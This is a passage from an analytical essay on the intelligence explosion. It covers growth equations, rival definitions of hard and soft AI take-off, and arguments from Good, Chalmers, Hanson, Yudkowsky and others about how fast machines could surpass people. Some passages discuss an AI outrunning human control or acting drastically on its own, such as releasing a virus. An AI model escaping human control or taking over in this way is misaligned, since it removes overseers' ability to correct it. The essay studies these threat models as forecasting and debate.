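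The later doublings in Solomonoff's series are implausibly short. The tenth would take about a day and a half, and the twentieth about two minutes. Within each doubling, the AI researchers would have to design a new generation of chips, manufacture them and move onto them. The table compares this series with one in which no doubling takes less than three months.

| Doublings completed | Speed compared with the start | Years taken with no minimum | Years taken with a three-month minimum |
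|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 16 | 3.75 | 3.75 |
| 5 | 32 | 3.875 | 4 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 3.996 | 5.25 |
| 20 | about 1 million | 3.999996 | 7.75 |

With the minimum, there is no singularity. At the end of year four, when the original series reaches infinity, the computers are 32 times as fast as at the start. From then on they double in speed every three months, so their speed grows exponentially, by a factor of 16 each year. They still reach more than a thousand times their starting speed after 5.25 years, only fifteen months later than in the singular case. By the end of year ten they would be more than 500 million times as fast as at the start, if nothing else limited growth.

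Practical limits would probably stop growth from reaching infinity in a finite time. Sustaining Moore's Law has taken more and more researchers and money, and chips have physical limits. Ord also expects each generation of improvement to take some minimum time, which differs from one kind of improvement to another. An AI system can rewrite the software around a model in seconds, a better training method may take months to pay off, and a successor to today's chip-making technology could take decades. Without the slower improvements, the fastest ones would soon run out.

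Ord therefore sketches a different course for an intelligence explosion. Progress is exponential at first, at the pace of human research. As AI takes over the work, rounds get shorter and growth becomes faster than exponential. When the rounds can't get any shorter, growth becomes exponential again, but much steeper, and finally levels off. This might happen far below the greatest intelligence that physics allows, for example because the machines lack data on some subjects or have reached the limits of one way of building chips. The sketch is plausible, but it isn't a forecast, because he doesn't estimate how short the rounds would become or how high the ceiling is.

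### Infinity and foresight

Ord is not sure that anyone in the field believes machine ability will become infinite. Researchers who use singular equations usually mean that the curve fits for a while, and that something outside the model changes the growth before the curve reaches infinity.

A measurement can reach infinity harmlessly. If engineers rate a system by the average time between its mistakes, that time becomes infinite when the system stops making mistakes, although its success rate has only reached 100 per cent. Ord compares this with the false singularity at the edge of Schwarzschild's black hole, which came from the choice of coordinates. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, publishes a "time horizon" that measures the length of the tasks a system can complete. Ord warns that this too could become infinite if a system did every task of a certain kind perfectly, even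 if it still lacked creativity or learned slowly.

A finite run of data also cannot show that a genuine singularity is coming. If A grew by 10 per cent one month, 20 the next and 30 the month after, and the pattern continued, it would grow roughly as e^(0.05t²), which is finite on every date, though the first few months might look like the start of a hyperbola. The theorem depends on what happens over infinitely many rounds, and researchers see only a few. Even a good fit can mislead, as the doomsday equation did by matching the total population for decades after the growth rate had begun to fall.

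This mathematics doesn't imply that the future is hidden. A hyperbola gives a definite value for every moment before its singular date, and the version of Solomonoff's example with a three-month minimum gives one for every date. The equations don't cover what the machines would do with their speed. A change can also be dangerous without a singular curve. Ord points out that if AI made research ten times as fast without changing the shape of the curve, the world would get a decade of progress every year.

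The date at which a singular formula breaks down may also be unrelated to actual events. Von Foerster's equation gives no meaningful population for dates after 2026.87, but at the 0.83 per cent growth rate that StatisticsTimes gives for 2026, the world went on adding about 190,000 people a day.

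## What "hard" and "soft" take-off mean

Machines can go from human-level ability to far beyond it within days, even if their growth never becomes infinite. Since at least 1998, writers have called this transition "hard" if it is fast and "soft" if it is slow, but they have disagreed about when it begins, when it ends and what to measure. The same events can therefore count as hard under one definition and soft under another.

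### The first uses

Vinge wrote about the speed of the transition before he had terms for it. In the 1993 essay, he expected it to be faster than any earlier technical revolution, and wondered what would happen "a month or two (or a day or two)" afterwards. He thought it might surprise even the researchers who caused it, and imagined them protesting that their earlier models had been catatonic and that they had only been adjusting some parameters. In a February 1995 talk, which Broderick quotes, he asked what people would build five months after the first thinking machine, and what the machine itself would build. He didn't treat any of these intervals as a definition.

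The term "soft take-off" goes back at least to Hanson's comment for the 1998 symposium. The comment was online by 17 August, when Hanson (1998), in *Upcoming Vinge Singularity Discussion*, invited the Extropian list to read it. He wrote that Vinge expected rapidly accelerating progress instead of a "soft take-off" lasting "about a century". Hanson put both phrases in quotation marks but gave no source, and neither appears in Vinge's remarks about speed in the 1993 essay. He may have taken them from an interview, since his introduction to the symposium mentions that Vinge had given several, but this is a guess. A century is much longer than the soft take-offs people discuss today.

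Vinge used both terms in his replies to the commentators, which Hanson announced on 2 September. He equated a soft take-off with a slow transition. His example of a hard take-off was an arms race between two states that both believed the first to reach superhuman intelligence would win. In his example, the contest narrowed to a few final hours.

Two weeks later, Vinge sent the list a scheme with three possible futures: no Singularity (or none that anyone could recognise), a hard take-off and a soft take-off. He gave no durations but ranked some scenarios by likelihood. He thought the most likely was a "very hard takeoff with fine-grained distribution", in which superhuman intelligence would arise from a great many small connected devices. The second most likely was no Singularity, because people would fail to manage the complexity of their software. Amplifying human intelligence tied for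 third with "Metaman", the writer Gregory Stock's idea that humanity and its machines are growing into a single superorganism. Vinge expected Metaman to bring a very gentle take-off. He recalled that someone in the audience at the 1982 conference thought this version had happened centuries ago.

Others on the list were already discussing how long take-off would last. On 12 September, Yudkowsky wrote that enhancing human intelligence would have "a relatively long takeoff time". The technology would first have to improve people, who would then improve the technology, while an AI that rewrote itself would complete the cycle in one step.

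Vinge defined the terms by duration in his slides of September 2005. In a soft take-off, the complete transition takes years, and people may disagree about exactly when it began and ended. In a hard take-off, it takes perhaps less than 100 hours and comes "without obvious precursors". He gave Charles Stross's novel *Accelerando* as an example of a soft take-off and, for a hard one, Greg Bear's story "Blood Music", in which a biologist's engineered cells become intelligent inside his body.

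One hundred hours is a little over four days, so these definitions don't cover a transition that takes three weeks or six months. In *Should we fear AI and singularity?*, an interview with the consulting firm Roland Berger, Vinge used looser definitions, saying that a hard take-off might last a few months or a few hours, and a soft one years or decades. The interviewer in 3:AM's *time will tell* still used the stricter figure, summarising a hard take-off to Vinge as a change within 100 hours.

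### Later definitions

Bostrom divided take-offs into three classes in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), based on how long a system takes to go from roughly human level to an intelligence vastly exceeding that of all present-day humanity combined. A fast take-off lasts minutes, hours or days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. The end point is higher than in his 1998 definition of superintelligence, which only required a system to far outdo the best individual humans. Much of what Vinge called soft is moderate on this scale.

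The reference article on the online forum LessWrong uses the older terms "hard" and "soft". It defines take-off as the period from when a system reaches some threshold of ability, often human level, until it is superintelligent and capable enough to control the fate of civilisation. A soft take-off lasts years or decades, and a hard one "minutes, days, or months". The article also describes a hard take-off as abrupt, local and outside human control. It doesn't explain how to classify a take-off that lasts ten weeks but proceeds steadily under supervision.

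"Local" comes from a different argument, an online debate in late 2008 between Hanson and Yudkowsky about whether generally intelligent AIs would be able to improve themselves very quickly, a possibility nicknamed "foom". They disagreed more about where the growth would happen than about whether it would be fast. Yudkowsky expected a single AI to outrun the rest of the world's ability to control it. Hanson doubted that any one project could get so far ahead, but he has argued that machine intelligence could make the world economy double within months, and he expected software copies of human brains to bring this about.

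The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed an economic test in his essay *Takeoff speeds* (2018). A take-off is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles, and fast otherwise. The word "complete" is important because any year in which output doubles is also part of a four-year interval in which it at least doubles. On the natural reading, the four years must end before the one year begins.

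Doubling output in four years requires growth of about 19 per cent a year, and doubling it in one year requires 100 per cent. At 3 per cent, roughly the recent rate, doubling takes about 23 years. Christiano's test depends only on the order in which the four-year and one-year doublings occur, not on a start or end point or the ability of any machine. The test gives no answer if output never doubles within a year, an outcome some people call "no take-off".

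A continuous take-off is one without large jumps over the earlier trend. *Continuous takeoff*, an entry in Issawiki, a wiki of notes on AI, points out that even a hard take-off can be continuous in the mathematical sense. An AI whose ability rises a thousandfold in an hour may still pass through every level on the way. Katja Grace of AI Impacts therefore measures a jump by the number of years of earlier progress it equals. If scores on a test have been rising by 5 points a year and a new system raises them by 50, that is a ten-year jump.

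The answer depends on which earlier trend one chooses. Someone who extrapolated from the eighteenth century would have badly underestimated technological progress in the nineteenth, even though the Industrial Revolution took generations. The wiki entry also lists "slow", "soft" and "gradual" as names for continuous take-off, although a take-off without jumps could still be short.

Tobias Baumann suggested measuring how quickly autonomous AI systems increase their share of the world's economic activity. This avoids having to decide when AI reaches human level, which may be impossible if machines surpass people in some fields long before others. He also allowed for measuring time by the pace of change, so that five calendar years contain more "economic time" if the economy is changing quickly, and more "political time" if society is.

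### One history, several verdicts

A hypothetical example shows how much these definitions differ. Suppose world output doubles between the start of 2028 and the start of 2032, as companies start using AI that is slightly below human level. AI reaches human level at the start of May 2032 and becomes superintelligent eight months later. It improves smoothly throughout, with no large jump above its earlier trend. World output doubles again during 2032.

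| Definition | Start | End | Measure | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vinge, 2005 slides | Not specified | Not specified | Calendar time and warning | Neither hard nor soft |
| Vinge, Roland Berger interview | Not specified | Not specified | Calendar time | Closer to hard |
| Bostrom, 2014 | Roughly human-level AI | Intelligence vastly beyond all humanity combined | Calendar time | Moderate |
| LessWrong | A threshold, often human level | Superintelligence able to control civilisation's fate | Mainly calendar time | Hard by duration |
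| Yudkowsky's "foom" | An AI able to improve itself | An AI the world can't control | One AI's lead over everyone else | Depends on who has the AI |
| Christiano, 2018 | None | None | Order of two doublings of world output | Slow |
| Continuous take-off | Any | Any | Jumps over the earlier trend | Continuous |
| Baumann | None | None | Growth in AI's share of economic activity | Depends on AI's share |

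Under Vinge's 2005 definition, the take-off is neither hard nor soft. It is too slow to be hard, since eight months is about 5,800 hours, and the four-year boom is an obvious precursor. It is too fast to be soft, since eight months is less than a year. This measures the transition from the arrival of human-level AI, but Vinge doesn't specify a starting point in his slides. If the transition begins with the boom in 2028, it lasts five years and is soft.

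Bostrom's classification depends less on the chosen endpoint. The machines might be superintelligent by his 1998 definition in December 2032 but need two more years to surpass all of humanity combined. Measured to that later point, the take-off would last two years and eight months, which is still moderate.

The label under Christiano's definition could change even if the machines did not. If output grew by 80 per cent from 2028 to 2032 instead of 100 per cent (about 16 per cent a year instead of about 19), the doubling in 2032 would come first, and the take-off would count as fast. Any test with a threshold has borderline cases, but here the label depends on a small difference in economic statistics, while most people would describe the event in terms of AI.

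### The dispute over "slow"

Few people would call a take-off "slow" if machines went from human level to superintelligence in eight months while the world economy doubled. A 2024 LessWrong post, *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*, argues that Christiano's term also misleads people about dates. The writer had long assumed that a slow take-off would take more calendar time, and feared that policymakers would make the same mistake.

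The post also argues that a slow take-off in Christiano's sense may bring powerful AI sooner. When progress is smooth, AI systems below human level already help develop better ones, whereas in a fast take-off AI contributes little to its own development until near the end, so the earlier work proceeds at a human pace. In the invented history above, superintelligence arrives in December 2032. In a fast take-off, AI might instead have little economic effect until 2040 and then go from human level to superintelligence in a week. The author held the overall view only weakly, as an expectation about the average case.

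The post proposes "smooth" and "sharp" instead, which its author had first suggested years earlier, and accepts "soft" and "hard" as an alternative. One reader defended the original words by comparing a drive from Los Angeles to New York that starts on Monday with a flight on Friday. The flight arrives later, but nobody would call it slower. The author answered that a friend who asks how soon you can be in New York wants an arrival time, and that people usually talk about AI in this way. The reader replied that someone carrying an ice-cream cake to a party cares how long the trip takes, because the cake will melt. The reader thought take-off speed was more like the cake example, but came away from the exchange thinking the terminology was bad.

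Others thought "smooth", "soft" and "gradual" were nearly as misleading because they suggest a change that ordinary people could follow. One commenter recalled people recommending Christiano's view as the sensible alternative to science fiction, although it resembled the Industrial Revolution at a hundred times the speed. If the Industrial Revolution lasted 150 years, a change at that speed would take a year and a half. Another commenter thought Christiano expected it to take more like five to ten years.

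Several readers wanted to replace the labels with numbers. One pointed out that "slow" meant more than ten years to some people and more than six months to others. This reader preferred to estimate the time between two named events, such as senior officials realising what is coming and AI systems becoming able to take over the world if they tried. Another suggested giving three figures, for transformative AI, fully human-level AI and superhuman AI. In mid-2024 this commenter's figures were 1.5, 1 and 0.5 years, while a colleague's were 4, 2 and 0.1. If the figures are successive waits, neither "slow" nor "fast" conveys both differences between the forecasts: the colleague expected human-level AI three and a half years later, but expected superhuman AI to follow it in about five weeks instead of six months.

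### What "hard" combines

People who call a take-off hard may mean that it is short, breaks with earlier trends, comes without warning, is the work of a single project, or changes the world abruptly. These properties often go together, but each can occur without the others.

A take-off can be short without any break in the trend. One commenter on the 2024 post imagined that training the first transformative AI takes 3 × 10³³ computing operations and training a superintelligence takes 10³⁴, about 3.3 times as many. If developers increase their computing power by that factor in a year, the two systems arrive a year apart on a smooth curve. Both might still be decades away, because assembling so much computing power could take that long.

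Smoothness also has several meanings. Progress may consist of many small innovations but come so unevenly that nobody can predict next year's. The same commenter therefore listed predictability separately, along with "tunability", which is whether developers can build systems at every level between a weak model and a strong one. Another reader noted that a benchmark trend may be smooth and predictable while its consequences remain uncertain. For example, a steady trend in test scores doesn't show which score a system needs before it can transform the economy.

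How much warning a take-off gives depends partly on who is watching. If a company secretly spent three years taking a machine from human level to superintelligence, the take-off would be soft by duration but might surprise everyone outside the company. Conversely, a three-day take-off could follow years of accurate public forecasts. Vinge's phrase "without obvious precursors" doesn't rule out subtle ones. Elsewhere in the 2005 slides, he compared the precursors of a hard take-off to those of an avalanche or an earthquake, which may exist without showing when the event will happen.

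The speed of a take-off is also independent of whether it happens in one project or across the whole economy. The scenario Vinge ranked first in 1998 was very hard and widely distributed, whereas Yudkowsky's was hard and local. A soft take-off could be local too, if one government kept a monopoly on advanced AI for twenty years. One commenter on the 2024 post proposed dropping the language of speed and asking instead whether take-off would be concentrated in a single AI, company or country. The commenter thought this would improve debate because people would have to explain how one laboratory could outcompete all the others.

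Another reader distinguished the speed of AI progress in calendar time from its speed relative to people. If humans keep up by learning from AI systems, using them as tools and sharing what they find out, a given rate of improvement will look less abrupt to them than to someone transported from today. Moravec's claim that the participants would find the transition smooth depends on a similar assumption. This reader doubted that people could keep up with minds as alien as advanced AI.

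People were already disagreeing in 1998 about the gap between what machines can do and what happens in the world. In the debate on the Extropian list, Finney suggested that economic growth might not be the right measure of progress, because laboratories could produce ideas far faster than society could adopt them. He predicted "social shear", with some people rushing ahead, others hanging back and still others trying to hold society together. Hanson replied that there had always been more ideas than people could implement, and that the rate at which people could absorb change had long been one of the limits on growth.

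Max More, a philosopher who contributed to the same symposium, separated the two kinds of speed most clearly. He wrote that even if superintelligence appeared suddenly, its effects on the world would be continuous, because it would need money, physical equipment and the cooperation of slower people and organisations. He expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". His scenario combines a hard take-off in ability with a soft take-off in effects.

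Conversely, a take-off could count as fast under Christiano's test even if machines took several years to go from human level to superintelligence. The commenter who proposed the training example doubted that, if AI arrived soon and improved mainly through better software, world output would grow by as much as 25 per cent a year before AI was far beyond human ability. In that case, output might not double in four years before it doubled in one.

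### Slow, then sudden

The definitions differ most on a take-off that changes speed. Suppose the economy grows as in the first history, but AI stays just below human level until December 2032. Then one system crosses a threshold and within three days becomes vastly more intelligent than all of humanity.

Bostrom would call this a fast take-off, and LessWrong would call it a hard one. It is still slow by Christiano's test, because a four-year doubling of output was complete before the one-year doubling began. The take-off is discontinuous, since the last step is far above the earlier trend. Three days is within Vinge's limit of 100 hours, but his second condition, about precursors, is hard to apply because the boom was an obvious precursor of powerful AI in general, while the jump itself may have had none.

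Issawiki's *Soft-hard takeoff* describes a scenario of this kind. The entry suggests describing the world before take-off separately from the speed of take-off. Its author suspected that Yudkowsky had been writing about the speed and Christiano about what came before. If so, much of what they wrote was compatible. The entry also quotes the engineer Eric Drexler, who expected any fast take-off to happen in a world "already far up the slope of a slow takeoff trajectory". He found it extremely implausible that people would face high-level AI without first having weaker systems that could be strategically decisive in the right hands.

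Disagreement remains about the order of events. One commenter on the 2024 post asked whether AI will transform the economy before some AI can do something physically drastic on its own, such as releasing a virus or destroying every computer it doesn't control. According to the commenter, Christiano's answer was "probably yes" and Yudkowsky's was "maybe". Both thought AI would eventually have such abilities.

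Forecasts that combine a soft take-off with a hard one are as old as the terms. In his message of September 1998, Vinge said that the amplification of human intelligence might be slow to develop and then explosive once it happened. In his comment for the symposium that year, Yudkowsky divided the Singularity into two stages, which neither "hard" nor "soft" alone would describe. During the "Horizon", which could last a generation, the first enhanced minds would speed up progress and disrupt society. The "Transcend", set off by an AI's runaway self-improvement, would follow and might take a fraction of a second.

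### The terms in 2025 and 2026

Recent public claims usually give even less detail than the older definitions. When Altman announced in June 2025 that take-off had started, he didn't name a starting event or predict how long it would last. Bostrom's definition starts take-off at roughly human-level AI, so Altman was apparently including the progress leading up to it. He described the shape of that progress as a smooth curve, and "gentle" in his essay's title refers to how people would experience it.

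Forecasts of particular milestones are easier to check, though each covers only part of a take-off. For example, Clark's forecast of an AI that trains its own successor gives a possible starting point for a take-off but not its duration.

If take-off began when Altman announced it in June 2025, and superintelligence arrived when Musk announced it in November 2026, take-off lasted 17 months. That would be moderate on Bostrom's scale, provided the machines had also surpassed all humanity combined, which is his stricter end point. It is far too long to be hard by Vinge's 2005 definition and rather short for a transition that takes "years". Christiano's test can't classify it yet, because world output, at 3 per cent growth a year, rises by only about 13 per cent in four years.

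## The arguments for a hard take-off and the replies

Good predicted an intelligence explosion but did not estimate how long it would take. Writers who expect a hard take-off have had to add arguments about time, drawn from human evolution, computer worms, idle hardware and the speed of electronic thought. Some of these arguments support the view that the transition would be short, others that it would be sudden and few people would see it coming, and others that a single project would pull far ahead of the rest of the world.

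### Good's argument in steps

Good's argument of 1965 runs like this when every step is explicit:

1. People will build an ultraintelligent machine, which far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So this machine could design a better machine than any that people could design, and therefore a better one than itself.
4. It will do so, and so will each of its successors.
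5. Each improvement makes the next at least as easy.
6. So machine intelligence will keep growing and leave human intelligence far behind.

The last part of step 3 follows because people designed the first machine, so a machine that can improve on the best human design can improve on its own. The explosion also depends on step 5, which Good did not state. Without it, each machine might build a slightly better one and the series could still end just above human level.

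The philosopher David Chalmers gave the argument a more careful form in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). He used "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He argued that, unless a "defeater" intervenes, there will be AI, AI will lead to AI+, and AI+ will lead to AI++. A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create others, such as a war, a ban or a lack of interest.

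Chalmers's argument that AI will lead to AI+ depends on what he called an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Having children creates human-level intelligence, but getting better at it doesn't produce cleverer children. Copying a human brain in software has a similar problem, because a more accurate copy is no cleverer than the original. Programmers can usually improve a program or a learning algorithm, however, so Chalmers expected AI produced by either method to lead to AI+ soon afterwards.

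For the step from AI+ to AI++, he relied on what he called the proportionality thesis, a version of Good's unstated premise. It holds that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. The thesis only has to hold until AI++ is reached. If AI++ requires 100 times human intelligence and each machine is 10 per cent more intelligent than its designer, 49 generations are enough.

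Those 49 generations would take 49 years at one a year, or less than a year at one a week, and the proportionality thesis is no reason to prefer either rate. Chalmers added a premise about speed, that the machines would run on hardware much faster than brains. Even so, he took "soon" to mean "within decades", though he thought "within years" would not be unreasonable. His version of the argument therefore supports the arrival of superintelligence, but it supports a hard take-off only with further premises about how long each generation takes.

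### Whether each step makes the next as easy

In his comment for the 1998 symposium, Hanson challenged the unstated premise that each improvement is as easy as the last. He thought people were imagining an engineer that makes itself 1 per cent smarter, then repeats the task a little faster because it is smarter, and so on. But engineers usually make the easiest improvements first, so later ones are harder.

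He gave several examples of people who got better at thinking without setting off an intelligence explosion. Students learn how to learn, but schools teach the most valuable ideas first, so further schooling eventually adds less and less. Factory workers improve with practice, but more slowly as time goes on. Average IQ scores rose greatly during the twentieth century, but at a steady pace. For decades, computers made engineers much more capable without accelerating Moore's Law, because chips became harder to design.

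Chalmers considered diminishing returns perhaps the most serious obstacle of this kind. In his example, a 10 per cent increase in intelligence leads to a 5 per cent increase in the next generation, then 2.5 per cent, and so on, so that even infinitely many generations raise intelligence by only about 21 per cent. He nevertheless thought that a 10 per cent gain was more likely to lead to breakthroughs and so to a larger gain in the next generation. As evidence, he compared Alan Turing with an average person. He suggested that Turing was only a relatively small amount better as a designer, but could design a computer when the average person could design nothing of importance.

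In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad found this example very weak. He pointed out that it comes from the beginning of computing, before anyone had used up the easy ideas, and so can't show that large gains will continue. He also thought it confused intelligence with skill in design. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer, and Turing's success is a reason to think he had a large advantage as a designer.

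Thorstad compared research to fishing in a pond. The fish near the surface are easy to fool and are caught first, while the rest are deeper and more cautious. Because the difficulty comes from the pond, a better angler catches more fish but still finds each one harder to catch than the last. Even a slow decline in returns would become large after many rounds of self-improvement. Thorstad accepted that this decline might not seriously hinder research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge, so his objection is strongest against growth through many orders of magnitude. A take-off could still be hard if returns collapsed only after AI had reached superintelligence.

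He also argued that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33 million times between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess and Go, exponential growth in computing power produced only linear growth in ratings.

The evidence from ratings, however, depends on the scale. Under the standard formula for expected scores, a player who gains 400 points multiplies their odds against an opponent of fixed strength by ten, so linear growth in rating is exponential growth in the odds. Chalmers had already noted that if the argument for an explosion works on one scale of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on another, such as a logarithmic one. Thorstad asked his opponents to name a plausible measure of performance that had grown exponentially. METR's time horizon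 is now an obvious candidate, though people can dispute whether the length of a task measures intelligence.

Harder problems don't rule out acceleration if the effort applied to them grows faster still. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* expresses this as a fraction:

rate of improvement = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled design work, and recalcitrance is how much of that work each unit of improvement requires. If recalcitrance doubles while optimisation power triples, improvement becomes 50 per cent faster. Bostrom gave reasons to expect low recalcitrance. For example, programmers might quickly simplify the first working copy of a human brain, or improve an AI by giving it a whole library to learn from. Thorstad agreed that such gains were plausible, but saw no reason to expect them to continue long enough to produce an explosion. Researchers have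 since tried to estimate both quantities.

### Worms and the rise of humankind

Vinge's arguments deal more directly with how fast a take-off could be. In *Signs of the singularity*, an essay for *IEEE Spectrum*, Vinge (2008) imagined researchers testing variants of a general theory until one experiment worked and transformed the world within hours. In a passage that Gizmodo's *Vernor Vinge's Latest Ideas About the Singularity in IEEE Spectrum* reproduces, he gave two reasons for taking this possibility seriously: the speed of malicious software such as the Slammer worm, and the rise of humans among the animals.

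The Slammer worm infected most of the vulnerable servers on the internet within about ten minutes in January 2003, before anyone could respond. It shows that software can suddenly spread abilities it already has across the world. But the worm didn't become more capable as it spread, so it gives no reason to expect rapid self-improvement. Slammer was also only 376 bytes long, while a leading AI model can be billions of times larger and needs powerful processors, so far fewer machines could run a copy.

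Vinge's comparison of machines with early humans does concern improvement. In his slides of September 2005, he considered the printing press, agriculture and fire as analogies for the Singularity, but thought the rise of humankind was perhaps the closest. Early humans could change the world orders of magnitude faster than other animals. If machines were as far ahead of us, he argued, we might see a similar runaway.

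This analogy gives a ratio of speeds, but the length of the take-off also depends on how much progress the machines have to make. Suppose they advance technology a thousand times as fast as people do. In 100 hours, Vinge's limit for a hard take-off, they would make about eleven years' worth of human progress. The take-off would be hard only if eleven years of research at the human pace were enough to get from human-level AI to superintelligence. If getting there required a century of research at that pace, the take-off would last about five weeks.

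The analogy also supports the idea that one group could pull far ahead, since no other animal kept up with humans. Vinge later became less attached to the analogy and suggested in *The Technological Singularity* (2010) that the Cambrian Explosion, when many of the main groups of animals appeared, might be a better comparison. That change lasted millions of years and produced many competing kinds of animal, so it supports the idea of a single winner much less.

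### Compounding, chimpanzees and idle computers

In *Hard Takeoff* (2008), written during his debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky begins his argument with two historical processes. Under roughly constant pressure from natural selection, the brains of human ancestors improved at a steady or accelerating pace. Human brains then stayed much the same while the knowledge they accumulated grew roughly exponentially. In both cases, the results did not improve the process that produced them. An AI that rewrote its own methods of thinking would also improve the process producing its results.

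Yudkowsky compared this with reinvesting the interest on a bond. An investor who puts £100 in a bond at 5 per cent and keeps the interest in a drawer has £350 after fifty years, while one who reinvests it at the same rate has about £1,147. He expected AI to have several such loops, one inside another. Improvements would then either soon stop leading to further improvements or accelerate until the AI went "FOOM". A soft take-off would require returns to diminish at exactly the right rate, which he compared to flying through a keyhole.

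Yudkowsky's main answer to Hanson's examples is that engineers with better computers still had ordinary human brains, so their steady progress is poor evidence about designers that improve themselves. He thought it would be very odd if Moore's Law kept its old pace once the improving computers were doing the research.

Readers challenged the keyhole argument in the comments. One asked how Yudkowsky could rule out six months if he couldn't predict whether take-off would last an hour or a day. Yudkowsky replied that astronomers who don't know exactly where an asteroid will go can still estimate the size of the small region it must pass through to hit the Earth. In his view, human timescales occupy a small part of the range of possible speeds, and people think otherwise only because they have no experience of the rest.

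Another reader noted that the equation for compound growth, dy/dt = my, has no keyhole, because the growth rate m can take any value. If m is 0.05 a year, y doubles in about fourteen years, and if m is 50, it doubles in about five days. Values in between give intermediate doubling times, so the equation doesn't divide take-offs into fast and slow ones.

The most damaging objection was that AI starts on the human timescale. People do all the early work, possibly for many years, and even a very capable AI would depend on the human economy for parts for some time. A speed chosen at random might well fall outside the narrow range of human speeds, but AI research starts inside that range and has to accelerate to leave it. Yudkowsky's argument is therefore better evidence that machines will eventually outpace humans than that they will do so suddenly.

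To argue that take-off could be sudden, Yudkowsky pointed to chimpanzees, which share about 95 per cent of our DNA but have built nothing like a civilisation. He thought general intelligence might therefore have a threshold, like a machine that becomes far more powerful when its last gear is added. He said the comparison only lightly suggested this, because the two lineages had been separate long enough to acquire many differences. *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (2008) describes a series of changes instead of a single one. Understanding others may have led to better self-understanding, then to language and politics, and then to stronger selection for outwitting rivals. He admitted that fossils could hardly show the order of these changes.

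Hanson thought the decisive step in the same history was instead a general ability to use language, which let people share and accumulate innovations in tools, farming and social organisation. Human brains need not be vastly better than chimpanzee brains at each mental task if they can learn from millions of other people. An AI trained on human writing has much of this advantage before it reaches human level, so it might not repeat the jump. But if Yudkowsky was right about a hidden threshold, a small change to an AI could have very large effects without much warning.

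Yudkowsky also expected spare computing power to produce a jump. In 2008 he thought hardware had run far ahead of AI theory, so people had extremely fast computers that they didn't know how to use for thinking. Once someone found the right theory, the machines to run it at high speed would already exist. Sandberg explained in 2010 that if the software comes early, the pace of hardware improvement limits progress at first, but if it comes late, there will be enough hardware to run many copies, or very fast ones, immediately. People who expect human-level AI to take a long time should therefore also expect a sharper take-off.

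This argument is somewhat weaker than it was in 2008. Developers made today's leading models by using more and more processors alongside better methods, so the hardware didn't sit unused until the theory was finished. A new method that did the same work with a thousandth of the computing power would still immediately create a large surplus of it. The discoverer would also have a lead until others learned the method.

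### Fast minds and slow work

The simplest argument for a short take-off is that machines could think much faster than people. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times per second, while processors perform billions of operations per second. Yudkowsky suspected that the brain processes so much in parallel mainly to make up for its slowness, and that a medium-sized group of computers could therefore think faster than a person while using less total computing power than the brain. One reader called this "patently false" and argued that the brain really does depend on parallel processing.

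The researcher Carl Shulman connected speed with copying in a guest post for the debate. According to the summary in *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff*, a project could start an intelligence explosion once it could run software copies of its own engineers faster than people. If the copies worked a million times as fast, they would do more than 11,000 years of thinking in 100 hours. Unlike the comparison with early humans, this argument allows enough time for even a very long research programme, provided that the research consists only of thinking.

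In his comment for the 1998 symposium, Max More accepted that people would build human-level AI and could then speed it up, but he doubted that superintelligence would quickly follow. A very fast thinker would still have to run experiments, wait for the results and work with slower people. It would also have only a human's imagination and limited ability to follow long chains of reasoning. More observed that people already have human-level intelligence and haven't made themselves more intelligent. He saw no reason why AIs should do better, and thought enormous improvements might take years, decades or even centuries.

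Chalmers's idea of an extendible method partly answers this. Researchers can edit a program and test the result the same afternoon, which they can't easily do with a brain. More also thought that a few fast minds would make little difference, because people can divide research among a whole community. Yudkowsky replied that dividing a problem among separate brains has no inherent advantage. If it did, he joked, evolution would have given humans four chimpanzee heads that argued with each other. One reader admitted that evolution had no easy route to four heads, but thought the argument survived because a brain with two arguing halves would have been much more plausible. There also need not be only a few fast minds, since their owners could copy them.

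More's point about experiments is harder to answer. Thorstad made it precise with an argument from the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues. If machines can speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit but can't speed up the rest, the whole process becomes at most ten times as fast. A research cycle that now lasts a year would still take more than five weeks. To fit it into 100 hours, machines would have to eliminate almost 99 per cent of the year. Machines could also redesign the process to need fewer experiments. One reader of *Hard Takeoff* reported that Yudkowsky thought people greatly overestimated how many observations an effective AI would need.

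The size of the bottleneck depends on what the machines are improving. They can test a change to a program in seconds, but building a chip factory requires mining, construction and large supplies of energy. A take-off based on software could therefore be much shorter than one that requires new hardware.

More also based his forecast of a "Surge" on delays outside the laboratory. He pointed out that businesses had used computers for decades before productivity gains became visible, because they first had to reorganise their work. This is evidence against sudden economic change, but it is little evidence of how fast an AI could improve inside a laboratory.

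Hanson also argued that if machines make calculation ten times cheaper, the economy produces more, but this one-time jump doesn't by itself make it grow faster afterwards. He accepted that larger economies might grow faster, so the jump could have some lasting effect. But that process had been under way for thousands of years and gave no reason to expect more than the historical acceleration. This reply works well against a single increase in speed, but it doesn't apply if each increase helps to produce another, as Yudkowsky expected.

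In the symposium, the physicist and novelist Gregory Benford objected that every singularity can be made non-singular by "a simple resistive term", and that there always is one. He meant that nothing works perfectly. Equipment would fail, power supplies would break down, and any small group that raced ahead would have to protect itself from the people it left behind. He thought most of humanity would take no part and barely notice.

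Benford was right that resistance can remove an infinity, but it need not prevent a hard take-off. Suppose ability A starts at 1 and grows according to dA/dt = A², with time in years, so that it reaches infinity after one year. Subtracting a resistive term of A³/1,000,000 keeps A below a million, but A still passes half a million only about six minutes after the original curve would have reached infinity. The take-off is soft only if the resistance becomes strong early, and Benford gave no estimate of its strength.

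### One project against the rest of the world

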